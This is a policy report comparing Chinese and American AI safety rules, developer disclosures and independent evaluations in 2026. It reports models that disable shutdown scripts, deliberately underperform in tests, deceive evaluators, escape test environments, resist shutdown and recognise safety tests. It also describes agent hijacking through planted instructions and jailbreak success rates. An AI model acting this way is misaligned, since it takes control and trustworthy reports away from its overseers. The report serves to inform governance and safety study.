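TC260 has described several of these dangers in detail, but in guidance that is not legally binding. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is the third edition of that guidance. The 2025 edition named weapons misuse and loss of control. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 wrote the new edition under the CAC's guidance and released it on 14 September at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week.

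It has a section on models that behave in ways their developers did not intend. Such a model might take system permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. TC260 says that, according to industry reports, this has already happened. Some models changed or disabled the shutdown script to keep running after being told to shut down. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done. Still others escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into real systems to improve their scores. This last example seems to refer to the Hugging Face attack.

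TC260 also writes that AI is beginning to improve itself, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human control. Two weeks earlier, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that get out of test environments and attack real systems, Reuters reports. These concerns are close to those of American safety researchers, and they suggest that Chinese regulators have noticed frontier risks.

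But the framework also covers many other things. TC260 calls innovation the "first priority" and, in another broad use of the word *anquan*, lists foreign export controls on chips and software among the safety risks of AI. An opinion column in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews, *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, considers the clause on export controls the most notable in the document.

The framework is guidance, so it doesn't require any particular test. Zhao says it asks developers to check safety during training but gives outside evaluators no enforceable right to be present. The framework may still influence later rules. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) described the 2025 edition as a "standards roadmap". OhmyNews expects the 2026 edition to lead to national standards, then to detailed rules for each industry.

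The existing chatbot standard took about two years to follow that path. A preliminary draft appeared in October 2023, TC260 published the technical document in February 2024, and the national standard took effect in November 2025. On a similar schedule, tests for deception or escape would take effect in late 2028. Even that date is uncertain. TC260 first described loss of control in its September 2024 framework, but the standard that the government issued seven months later doesn't list it.

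### Newer Chinese measures

China's newest measures mostly concern AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that lists "operational loss of control" as a risk. They told developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents, and at recovering afterwards. They also expect developers to inform users about decisions an agent makes on its own, and to leave the final decision to the user.

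This policy's legal force is not entirely clear. Reuters calls its contents rules, whereas Mint calls the 2026 documents on agents guidelines. It is safest to treat the policy as an official instruction that sets no specific test. A company could hardly ignore an instruction from three ministries, but "improve your ability to intervene" is difficult to enforce until somebody defines how much improvement is enough.

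China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety that could supply that definition. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters it would be the first of its kind in the world. If it contains real tests, it would be a stronger requirement than the recommended standard for chatbots. In July, TC260 also published a voluntary practice guide on deploying agents securely, and in September it asked for public comments on another voluntary guide about developing them.

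The industry ministry has a separate project to build a safety benchmark, a set of tests for comparing models. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that a research centre under the ministry began recruiting companies and experts for it in July. The centre said current frameworks don't meet the need for safety governance. Its benchmark will measure qualities such as privacy protection, fairness and resistance to attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

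The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the chatbot standard. The research centre helped to draft that standard, so the benchmark will probably use the same list. If so, it could improve the existing tests without extending them to more risks. The law does not require developers to use it.

China's rules on services that imitate human personality or companionship took effect on 15 July 2026. They address worries such as users becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot, a harm that has little to do with political control. As the date approached, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom humanlike agents. Losing that feature would hurt their business.

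China has also announced a law that would cover AI over its full life cycle, but it is not yet binding. If the law does cover development, it could bring in-house models under supervision, which the Interim Measures do not do.

### What American law requires

No general federal law requires an American company to test a chatbot before releasing it. CAISI's testing agreements with leading developers and the early access under Trump's June order are voluntary, and the bill that would require government review of the most powerful models has not passed.

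The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary too. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them, according to the Associated Press. An auditor of internal controls would normally check whether a company follows its own procedures, not whether its model is dangerous. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The accord is legally no stronger than the safety pledge that seventeen Chinese companies signed in December 2024.

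State law goes further. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026, and it applies to developers who train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The act defines catastrophic risk as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve one of these:

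- expert-level help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight;
- a model escaping the control of its developer or user.

If a large Californian developer has built the chatbot, it must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and then follow that framework. By the day it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, including how far it used outside evaluators, though it doesn't have to use any. No official has to approve the launch, and the act sets no pass mark. The developer could release a model with worrying test results if its own framework allowed the release and the company didn't mislead the public.

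California's act covers models that the public can't use. A large developer has to send the state's emergency services office summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. For the smallest company subject to all of the act's duties, that is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, so the threat of bad publicity may matter more than the fine.

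New York's RAISE Act is similar. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. The Illinois law also relies on disclosure. These laws make it easier for outsiders to find fault with a developer's methods than the Chinese procedure does, because a company in China submits its assessment to the CAC and doesn't have to publish it.

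The two countries' rules would therefore catch different failures. A chatbot that called Taiwan an independent country would have trouble getting past the CAC, but California would not object. If a chatbot could help someone make a pathogen, a large Californian developer would at least have to explain publicly how it had assessed that danger, while a Chinese developer could complete its filing without ever testing for it. California addresses such frontier risks more clearly, but it has almost no power to stop a launch in advance. The CAC has much more of that power but no clear duty to use it against those risks.

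The table sets out the main requirements as they stood in late November 2026.

| Requirement | Country | Legal force | Harm covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security assessment and filing under the Interim Measures | China | Binding | Banned content, discrimination, and violations of privacy and other rights |
| GB/T 45654-2025, the standard for the assessment | China | Recommended, but supports filing | The 31 listed risks in training data and answers |
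| Rules on human-like services | China | Binding since July 2026 | Emotional dependence and related harm to users |
| May 2026 policy on agents | China | Official policy without a specific test | Agents acting improperly or out of control |
| National standard for agent safety | China | Draft; mandatory if adopted | Unsafe behaviour by agents |
| TC260's practice guides on agents | China | Voluntary; one still a draft | Insecure development and use of agents |
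| Industry ministry's safety benchmark | China | Voluntary; not yet finished | 31 risks, probably those in the chatbot standard |
| Framework 3.0 | China | Voluntary guidance | A wide range, including deception of evaluators, escape and self-improvement |
| Full-life-cycle AI law | China | Announced | Not yet settled |
| CAISI testing agreements | United States | Voluntary | Mainly national security risks, such as cyberattacks and weapons |
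| Early access under the June 2026 order | United States | Voluntary | Mainly cyber risks |
| White House accord: internal controls, outside auditor, board committee | United States | Voluntary | Weak oversight within companies |
| California: publish a safety framework and risk assessments, report incidents | United States | Binding | Catastrophic risks, including weapons and loss of control |
| New York: publish safety protocols, report incidents | United States | Binding from January 2027 | Catastrophic risks |
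| Illinois: disclose how developers test | United States | Passed into law | Catastrophic risks |

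## What safety tests do developers run and publish?

Chinese companies don't have to publish their safety assessments, and California lets developers choose their own tests, so outsiders in both cases depend mostly on what companies choose to reveal about their testing. Judged by what they publish, the leading American companies look more cautious than the leading Chinese ones, because they disclose much more about whether their models could help someone make a weapon or escape human control. But one American company, xAI, scored below two Chinese competitors in summer 2026, and the overall gap narrowed that autumn.

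### A count of 857 Chinese models

In October 2026, SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, published a review of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (also called Z.ai). The researchers could match a published safety result to the particular model for 31 of the releases (3.6 per cent), according to *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. Only nine (1.1 per cent) had such a result at or before launch.

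Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) describes how the researchers searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for a number, or at least a substantive conclusion, about harmful answers, privacy, refusals, dangerous abilities or resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). They did not count general statements that a company had tested its model. DeepSeek has published a statement of this kind, which mentions safety evaluations, simulated attacks and internal systems for managing risk but doesn't show how any particular model did.

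SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases. Neither Reuters nor Arab48 explains the 13 releases this leaves unaccounted for. They probably had some disclosure that fell short of the standard, such as a general statement about testing or a result for a related model.

The 3.6 per cent figure is a poor guide to how these companies treat their most important models. The nine companies made 857 releases, about 95 each, so the total must include many minor ones, and 116 were research models. If a company published a thorough safety report on one model and also released it in six other sizes, SemiAnalysis would credit only one release out of seven, because it did not extend a main model's result to its other versions. The count also goes back to 2021, before ChatGPT, when developers in any country rarely published such tests. SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures to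 rank the companies, because the companies name their versions differently.

Some of the 813 releases almost certainly went through tests that outsiders never saw. For instance, any general chatbot that opened to the Chinese public after August 2023 had to go through filing. CAICT, the research institute under the industry ministry, also tests Chinese models. In July 2025 it released evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT keeps most of its results anonymous.

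SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American companies, so its count can't show which country's developers publish more. The same method might also produce a low percentage for American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major launches, as Reuters points out, but Google and Meta have also released many small or specialised models that get much less attention.

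SemiAnalysis also found that, as of September, no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model along with public tests of its dangerous abilities in all three of cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. This finding is more useful because it leaves out minor models, so the number of small releases can't explain it, though weaker models might explain part of it.

Concordia AI, the Beijing consultancy, counted companies instead of releases and found that five of ten leading Chinese firms reported safety results between June 2025 and May 2026. This is compatible with SemiAnalysis's much lower figure, since Concordia counts a company that published even one report. The record is better than 3.6 per cent suggests, but the other five firms reported no results in a year when their models were improving quickly.

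### How experts grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades American and Chinese companies by the same method, so their results can be compared directly. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence came from published material and a survey that the institute sent to the companies. Seven experts then gave each company a grade from A to F in each area, and the institute averaged their scores. The panel included Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

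The table shows the American and Chinese companies' overall results and their results in three of the six areas. The institute scores a C as 2.0 and a D as 1.0. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company.

| Company | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- |
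| OpenAI | United States | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | United States | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- |
| Zhipu | China | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | United States | F (0.65) | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | D- | F |

The five American companies' grades average 1.78, and the three Chinese companies' grades average 0.74. But the grades of Anthropic and xAI, both American, differ by almost twice as much as those averages do, so a company's nationality is a poor guide to its grade.

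All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and testing by outsiders. Zhipu and Alibaba did better than Meta and xAI on current harms, which include public safety benchmarks, privacy and how a company responds to incidents. This fits Chinese law's emphasis on what a chatbot tells its users.

The institute gives Chinese companies some credit for meeting legal duties, but it says the ratings of Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect the Chinese regulatory environment and not "independent safety leadership". A company's compliance with the law is better evidence of the government's caution than of the company's. The institute also calls leaving existential safety entirely to government guidance "complete passivity". That criticism is reasonable for frontier risks, because the government hasn't told companies what to test for.

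The index rewards openness as well as careful work. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to answer the survey, though xAI, an American company, didn't answer it. A Chinese developer that tested its models thoroughly but kept the results private would still get poor marks. That is defensible in an index meant to inform the public, but an F for risk assessment doesn't prove that a company ran no tests.

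### Pledges and safety policies

Chinese companies have promised to do more than the law requires. Seventeen of them signed the AI Safety Commitments of December 2024, which included testing models for severe threats before deployment, being open about the abilities of frontier models and setting up teams to manage the risks. Western developers had made similar promises at a summit in Seoul that May, which supports Scott Singer's view that the pledge is a sign of agreement between the two industries.

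The signatories' later actions are better evidence than the disputed meaning of *anquan* in the pledge. DeepSeek signed the pledge and later released the weights of its V3.2 model without documenting any safety tests, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The company may have tested the model privately, but it had also promised transparency.

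*The problem with DeepSeek*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, acknowledges that V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. It argues that DeepSeek should have tested the model anyway, because some later model will be dangerous and nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. It gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. After its release, people discovered that it could produce images of child sexual abuse, and copies still circulate even though the official version is gone.

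DeepSeek has published unflattering results at other times. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, from the China Media Project, cites a figure in the company's technical papers showing that jailbreaks worked on its model up to three times as often as on comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek said that a separate "risk control system" dealt with the problem. The China Media Project wasn't convinced, because its staff easily got past the safeguards on DeepSeek's website. Still, DeepSeek could have left the comparison out, which suggests that it cares about more than its image.

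American companies have usually gone beyond a pledge and published a frontier safety policy, which sets out which dangerous abilities the developer will look for and what it will do if it finds them. The first appeared in September 2023. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined them later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies in August 2025, none of them Chinese. The Chinese company Zhipu was among the original sixteen, but in 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no such policy published by Zhipu, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

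These policies are weaker than they used to be. In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic made an unusually demanding promise to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own, and its reviewers wrote that this "moving goalpost" had undermined safety frameworks generally.

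Anthropic's change matters because promising to stop work whatever competitors do meant accepting delay and lost business for the sake of safety. Without that promise, how careful the company is in a crisis may depend on how far ahead it is. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. The leading Chinese companies had no published policies containing such a promise, so Anthropic's change brings it closer to them, but it doesn't show that they are as careful as Anthropic.

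### What changed in autumn 2026

Tencent (2026) launched its Hy4 model on 4 November and said it would release the model's weights and system cards in the coming days. The main system card is 81 pages long and includes outside evaluators' tests for frontier risks. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that no major Chinese AI company had published such third-party tests in a system card before.

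Tencent had already put Hy4 into several of its cloud and workplace products when it announced the card. Under SemiAnalysis's method, Hy4 would therefore count as having published results, but not by launch. California law would have required a large developer to publish its summary on the day of release. The delay matters less if the card came out with the weights, as Tencent planned, because releasing the weights is the step a company can't reverse.

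DeepSeek instead paid Concordia AI to assess its V4 Pro model in five areas of risk, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*, which draws on the South China Morning Post, Concordia found that the model had only a "limited capacity" to copy itself or deceive its developers, but that it resisted being shut down in some tests. The August version of V4 Pro was substantially safer than the one DeepSeek released in April.

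Paying an evaluator creates a conflict of interest. Concordia may hope for more work from DeepSeek, and it has also evaluated Zhipu's models jointly with that company. But Concordia says that DeepSeek agreed not to review, change or block the findings. On those terms DeepSeek risked paying for bad publicity, such as the finding that its model sometimes resists being shut down. The agreement is some of the better evidence that a Chinese developer has given something up for the sake of safety, even if it was something small.

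A developer that commissions a test can still choose which model to submit and when. DeepSeek had already released its August version when the results appeared, so the results could inform users and later models but not the decision to release it. Evaluators who work without the developer's help avoid some of these problems. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group that helped Tencent assess Hy4, also tested a newer DeepSeek model without funding from DeepSeek and with only the access any customer has, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*.

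Tencent's other outside evaluator was Alice, an Israeli-American start-up. It is a little surprising that a Chinese company let a partly American firm look for dangerous abilities in its best model, given how little the two governments trust each other. The choice may help Tencent win foreign customers, who are more likely to believe an evaluator from outside China.

The change began before Tencent's launch. In August, the newsletter Inferential Gap (2026) credited Zhipu with two of the most significant steps on frontier safety by any Chinese developer. So far the change involves only two or three companies, and it is too early to tell whether they will publish similar tests for their next models.

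### The same harms in Chinese and American reports

*Cyberattacks.* UA.News' *Tencent unveils Hy4 AI model with safeguards against cyber misuse* reports that Tencent's internal teams found no significant concern that Hy4 would help with cyberattacks in the areas they tested. Tencent had also kept data on offensive hacking out of the model's training. American developers have reported much more alarming results. Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working programs to exploit them without human guidance. OpenAI let UK AISI test GPT-5.5's cyber abilities and the safeguards against their misuse.

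*Biological and chemical weapons.* Tencent acknowledges that Hy4 has extensive biological knowledge but considers it less able to design open-ended experiments than some of the most advanced models. The comparison is relevant because planning an experiment is harder than recalling facts and probably matters more to someone trying to make a pathogen. But a model can be weaker than its competitors and still be dangerous. Anthropic instead judges its models against thresholds set in its safety policy. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel weapons.

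OpenAI also sets thresholds, and it treats biological and chemical weapons as one of the main dangers to track. The Future of Life Institute wants both companies to make their thresholds more measurable, since a qualitative threshold lets a developer decide that its own model falls just short. Still, outsiders can argue about whether a model has crossed a threshold published in advance, which they can't do with Tencent's comparison with other models.

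*Loss of control.* Concordia tested V4 Pro for behaviors that American safety researchers also test for, such as copying itself, deceiving its developers or resisting shutdown. Anthropic goes further in at least two ways. It tests how well its models can carry out AI research by themselves, which could speed up the development of more powerful models, and it checks for scheming, in which a model hides its aims from the people who oversee it. The Future of Life Institute praises Anthropic for working hard to draw out a model's full abilities in these tests, because a dangerous model can look safe if testers don't.

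The Chinese assessment seems no narrower than American practice on manipulation. Concordia included harmful manipulation among its five areas, and Google DeepMind recently added it to its safety framework.

Anthropic and OpenAI publish worse news about their models than Tencent does. This must be partly because their models are more powerful, so the difference doesn't prove that Tencent is hiding something or that Anthropic is careless. Anthropic's willingness to publish results that regulators and journalists can use against it is better evidence of caution. DeepSeek has now done something similar with V4 Pro, though Concordia's report also warns that people with enough technical skill can undo the safety improvements in a model whose weights they can download. American companies mostly keep their best models closed, so anyone wanting to misuse one usually has to get past the company's safeguards.

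### Can anyone check what American companies report?

An American system card is largely a company's account of its own product, and outside testers often have incomplete information. UK AISI spent six hours attacking the safeguards on GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many kinds of harmful request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and its own outside testers had confirmed this, but UK AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concludes that the public has only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

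Similarly, only Tencent's word supports its statement about cyberattacks. OpenAI did at least let an expert government body look for weaknesses in GPT-5.5, and the public knows about the jailbreak because that body found it. But nobody outside the company could confirm that the jailbreak had been fixed.

The other American companies vary widely. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team. xAI's tests did not cover the ability to do AI research, and the company had no procedure for using worrying results to decide whether to release a model. Even well-reported tests do little for safety if they can't affect a release. Alibaba and Zhipu publish less than xAI about dangerous abilities, but their products perform better than xAI's on everyday safety, and it isn't clear which of the three companies takes the largest risks.

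Meta has a reasonable policy on whistleblowing, but the institute thinks the company has undermined it by enforcing an agreement that stops people from criticising Meta. Whistleblowing matters for testing because employees are often the only people who know which results a company left out.

Even the top three companies have weaknesses that a system card wouldn't reveal. The previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported that the best performers still lacked independent oversight, and the newer edition gives examples. OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI also tends to evaluate the risks of using a model internally after its staff have begun using it widely, which is too late to prevent an early accident. It remains unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release without the agreement of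 senior executives.

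## How do Chinese models perform in independent safety tests?

Tests by outsiders are usually better evidence than a developer's own report, because the testers don't need the model to do well. In most of these tests, Chinese models have been easier to misuse than American ones. But results vary a lot between Chinese companies, and a weak safeguard doesn't always mean the developer was careless.

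### CAISI's evaluations

The table lists five evaluations of Chinese models that CAISI published between September 2025 and July 2026, the last jointly with UK AISI. All five measured what the models can do, but only three reported on safeguards.

| Chinese models | Published | American models compared | Tests | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | 19 benchmarks, including 13 of performance | Hijacking and jailbreaks |
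| Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | 8 benchmarks of ability and a censorship test | No results |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | 9 benchmarks of ability | No results |
| Zhipu's GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.5, Mythos Preview and three versions of Opus | 9 benchmarks of ability and several safeguard tests | Hijacking, cyber and biology |
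| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | July 2026 | The strongest American models at cyber tasks | 41 hacking tasks and a simulated attack on a company network | Whether they stopped the attacks |

**DeepSeek, 2025.** The worst results are in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI tested for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a website, to make the agent work for the attacker. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

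R1-0528 also did badly against jailbreaks. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, the model responded to 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports a similar gap on requests for help with tasks such as phishing and creating malware. DeepSeek's models gave detailed answers in at least 95 per cent of those tests, while the American models complied in 5 to 12 per cent. Gaps this wide are unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were chosen.

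CAISI could have warned users much sooner. A former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department wrote in Just Security, an online forum on law and policy, that CAISI had tested R1 within a week of its release. The results then stayed inside the government for months because Commerce Department leaders couldn't decide what to do with them.

CAISI's evaluations of Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly measure ability. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the Communist Party's talking points when it was asked in Chinese, but only 7 per cent in English. It put V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models, while the benchmarks DeepSeek chose had suggested a lag of about two months. Neither result shows how easily someone could misuse the models, though the lag helps in judging how much harm misuse might do.

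Zhipu released **GLM-5.2** in June 2026, when it was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most informative of the five on safeguards, and its results are mixed.

To test for hijacking, CAISI ran each model as an agent in a simulated office and planted malicious instructions in its emails, calendar and documents. It used the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each model, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. The tailored attacks covered only one malicious task, so it makes sense that CAISI called GLM-5.2 only "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

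CAISI also wrote 30 cyber requests with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved building an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw.

In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones. It also gave more of the detail that the questions asked for. CAISI scored the answers for compliance and detail but not accuracy, so some may have been wrong. Jailbreaks often made the model's answers less detailed.

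These weaknesses matter less if the model can't do much damage, and GLM-5.2 was well behind the best American models at hacking. It scored 21 per cent on an exploit-building benchmark, against 41 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 57 per cent for Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes another evaluation, which found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the leading American models in overall ability but far behind them on safety.

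Moonshot launched **Kimi K3** on 16 July 2026. The British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week later, while Moonshot was still preparing to release the weights. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations.

Kimi K3 was better at these tasks than GLM-5.2. In a simulated attack on a small company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the institutes had built in a route for the attacker, so a real company would be a harder target. Still, Chinese developers can no longer assume that their best models are too weak to need restrictions.

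The institutes switched off some of the American models' safeguards for this assessment so they could measure the models' full abilities. The assessment therefore shows that Kimi K3's safeguards were weak, but not how much weaker they were than American ones.

The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment* reports that Kimi K3 later escaped a cyber test environment that UK AISI had developed and reached information outside it. Frontier Security, the American research firm that announced the escape, warned that other models with strong reasoning could probably do the same, so the incident also reveals a weakness in the test environment. OpenAI's agents had gone further in the July attack on Hugging Face.

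### What Chinese evaluators found

Chinese institutions have also found serious weaknesses in Chinese models, though they often don't name the models. In April 2024, CAICT, an institute under the industry ministry, published its first AI safety benchmark, which included tests of whether a model sought power or showed hostility to humanity. In late 2024, CAICT tested seven language models and nine models that also handle images against several kinds of attack.

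In summer 2025, ChinAI's *Abandoned?* found that CAICT was publishing new results every quarter, while two other Chinese safety benchmarks had not been updated since January 2024 or earlier. The newsletter criticised CAICT for narrowing its tests to hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), but withdrew this criticism after finding that CAICT had also tested coding models.

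The July 2025 results from those coding tests covered 15 models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. ChinAI reports that CAICT rated two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". It also reported that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful content rose by 200 per cent when attackers tried to elicit it. CAICT didn't name that model, so the finding is little help to customers choosing between products.

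CAICT invited companies to register for its 2026 round, planned tests for June and July, and promised to issue certificates and publicise the results. The round also covers AI agents and smartphones. Entry is voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result could stay out.

Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) examined frontier risks more directly. It assessed recent Chinese and Western models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, deception and self-replication. It used a red line for unacceptable risk and a lower yellow line as a warning. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for deception or self-replication.

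The cyber result is now out of date. Models improved a great deal over the following year, and Kimi K3 then succeeded in the simulated network attack. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) added more complex cyber tests and examined whether agents become less safe as they add to their own memory and tools. But the five areas it updated do not include biological and chemical dangers, a significant omission given how readily Chinese models answered CAISI's biology questions.

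DeepSeek's own technical papers also showed that jailbreaks worked better on its model than on competitors', so CAISI's findings on DeepSeek are hard to dismiss as American propaganda. Like CAISI's results, CAICT's ratings varied, ranging from "controllable" to high risk, which is evidence against a blanket judgement of Chinese models.

A company's ranking can also depend on which danger the test covers. *DeepSight* (2026), a safety-testing toolkit, ranked 14 models on frontier risks. Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air came last overall but first on the measure of risks from AI research. DeepSeek-R1 did best on the measure of sandbagging (deliberately performing badly in a test) but worst on a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone make weapons. All the models did poorly on manipulation, with an average safety score of 18.8 per cent.

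### Models that recognise a test

A model's test score may not reflect how it behaves in ordinary use, because some models can tell when they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a study by Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore. The laboratory's founders used a test developed by Anthropic, which puts a model in a fictional situation that threatens its goals or its continued operation. They measured how often the model recognised the test.

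Within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising safety tests to approaching American levels. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports recognition scores of 60 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, 39 per cent for Zhipu's GLM 5.1 and 17 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80 per cent, the highest in the study. The researchers attributed DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning, so it is not a sign that the model is more honest.

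It is less clear how much the models changed their behaviour. The Next Web describes them as adjusting their answers, but Chow presents this mainly as a risk of models recognising tests. A model could recognise a test without changing its behaviour.

Even so, the study is a reason to trust good scores less, particularly those of the more capable models. It may weaken the case for American models more than the case against Chinese ones, since the American model in the study recognised the test most often. Bad scores are harder to dismiss, although a model might agree to something harmful because it has worked out that the situation is fictional. Recognising the test is probably less of a problem with direct questions about biology, which look much like what a real user might ask, than with an elaborate story about a company planning to replace its AI.

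Clement Neo, one of the founders, told Chow that developers' own tests might not reflect how a model acts after release. The same applies to China's filing procedure, where officials rely heavily on how a chatbot answers test questions.

### Can CAISI's comparisons be trusted?

CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American companies to win. When it published the DeepSeek results, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI has been renamed, and NIST's page about it, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives it the job of assessing "adversary" systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards.

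Political pressure could affect which results the public sees even if every test is fair. CAISI released its findings on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July 2026, after officials had reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations. If the government keeps publishing poor results for Chinese models while holding back results for American ones, Chinese models will look worse by comparison than they are.

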